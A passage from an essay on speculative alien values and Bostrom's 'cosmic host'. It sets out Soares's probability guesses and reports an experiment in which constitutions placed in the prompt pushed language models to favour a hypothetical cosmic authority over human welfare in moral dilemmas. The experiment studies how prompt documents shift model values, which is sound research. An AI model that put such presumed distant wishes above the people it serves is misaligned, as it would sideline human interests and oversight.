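Soares, working with Rob Bensinger, has given real guesses, unlike the invented ones in the table. They first suppose that humanity never builds superintelligence. In that case, Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually take control of our part of the universe, 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and 20% that humans keep it. He then considers how good the results would be, on a scale from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", by the standards humans would hold on reflection.

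He expects most futures under alien control to be "pretty good" or "meh", and better on the whole than an empty universe. He gives strong dystopia, in which something works to make the world as bad as possible, a probability below 0.5% in every scenario. He ranks a future guided by humanity's considered wishes first, followed by one run by humans without superintelligence, one run by a random alien species, and one run by a misaligned AI that humans built. He suspects that value drops sharply at each step.

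Soares describes his numbers as unstable and off the cuff, and they don't come from a quantitative model. Some depend on a theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out. If his picture of the mind is broadly right, he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. He gives a one in four chance that the picture contains huge mistakes and doesn't say what to expect in that case, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 19% to 50%.

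He prefers aliens to a misaligned AI because of their origins. Evolution shaped both us and the aliens, so he thinks their values could overlap with ours to a large extent, but he finds this implausible for an AI built with anything like current methods. But if language models have picked up some of our values from human text, the last two places in his ranking could be reversed.

Soares acknowledges that overlap with our values isn't always good. A mind that understands suffering might enjoy it in others and so have a reason to torment them, which a mind with nothing in common with us would lack. He guesses that overlap helps on balance. Others disagree about how alien control would compare with human control. Buhler's reading list includes an essay by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who consider space colonisation by other agents worse than colonisation by our descendants, and a reply by DiGiovanni,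 who disputes this.

### Telling language models about the cosmic host

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether language models would defer to a cosmic host if instructed to take it seriously. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the instructions were a constitution modelled on an early one of Anthropic's. Language models amended it in a simulated debate, playing six delegates who included a Kantian, a consequentialist and a spokesman for the cosmic host. The researcher varied the cosmic host's weight in the result, up to 90%, and put the finished document in the prompt.

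The models then answered 30 moral dilemmas. Each had one answer that prioritised human welfare, one that prioritised reducing suffering and one that followed the host's presumed wishes. In one dilemma, trillions of simulated beings suffer to keep a cosmic project running. Most results come from three runs of each dilemma.

Without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 favoured reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, more than the Claude Opus and GPT models did. With the 90% constitution, it chose that answer 17 percentage points more often. The same constitution affected three Claude models quite differently.

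| Change with the 90% constitution, in percentage points | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Three points is about one dilemma in thirty, so the result for Opus 4.6 is hard to distinguish from no change. Opus 4.5 did change, but mostly towards reducing suffering. The constitution made preventing severe suffering an overriding duty, which led several models to abandon the host's answer in the dilemma about the simulated beings.

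A shorter constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to act as one would want similar agents everywhere to act. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of host answers by 25 points, more than the full document did. Perhaps the model responded to the reasoning and not just to the mention of aliens. But the shorter document also left out the duty to prevent suffering, which could explain the difference. A scrambled constitution of the same length would have been a useful control, but the researcher didn't test one.

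When asked what they cared about least, all the models except Gemini ranked the host's answer last. In a long debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to lean towards the host had given up by about the 24th turn. Even Gemini defended its boldest cosmic proposals by saying that they would help our own civilisation survive. In two group discussions, it also misread its instructions, insisting that a constitution which gave the host a 10% chance of existing had given a figure closer to 90%.

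These results are relevant to Bostrom's proposal because a document in the prompt would apparently not be enough to make most of these models defer to distant minds. Newer versions have since replaced the models. The results provide almost no evidence about the distant minds themselves. Human text and human developers shaped the models, and language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on human science fiction, fantasy and myth. None of this came from another civilisation, so the answers would have been the same whatever aliens are like.

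Two versions of Gemini provide another example. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more human-centred to begin with, by 12. Something Google did between the two releases presumably explains these differences, which are not evidence that the cosmic host had become less popular.

### Would distant minds even be rational?

Nearly every argument so far treats distant minds as agents that have preferences and choose suitable means. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. Octopuses have dexterous arms and dolphins have large brains, but neither has built a radio telescope, and perhaps neither has ever had a use for one. Many animals behave sensibly in their own surroundings by following simple rules, without anything like a utility function.

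This is a strong objection to forecasts about alien life in general. It is weaker against forecasts about the minds that Buhler and Bostrom discuss, because a species that never builds technology won't colonise galaxies or belong to the cosmic host. Minds that do must be good at achieving goals over long periods. They needn't also be rational in the sense of responding to moral reasons, or accept the reasoning that Oesterheld relies on. The cooperation he describes requires other minds to treat their own choices as evidence about ours, and human philosophers still disagree, after decades of study, about whether anyone should.

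A deeper worry is that no observation could show any of these forecasts to be wrong. The reader who doubted Buhler's project recommends Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, a large work from the 1970s that discusses eleven "metalaws" for first contact, devised by an Austrian space lawyer in 1970. The reader contrasts the outlook of that period with the present fashion for expansionist superintelligences that trade across universes, and suspects that both are largely guesswork. If so, forecasts of alien values may reflect the ideas of their decade more than anything about aliens.

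Parts of the forecast can be tested on Earth, though. Biologists can compare how animals that breed in different ways treat strangers, and researchers can test whether machines trained without human text fail in similar ways when their rewards differ. Such work bears on P(V | O), the values that a given origin tends to produce, but it can't establish how common each origin is elsewhere. Astronomers might learn a little about that by looking for waste heat, which any civilisation that computes on a vast scale must give off, but they couldn't tell from the heat what the computation was for.
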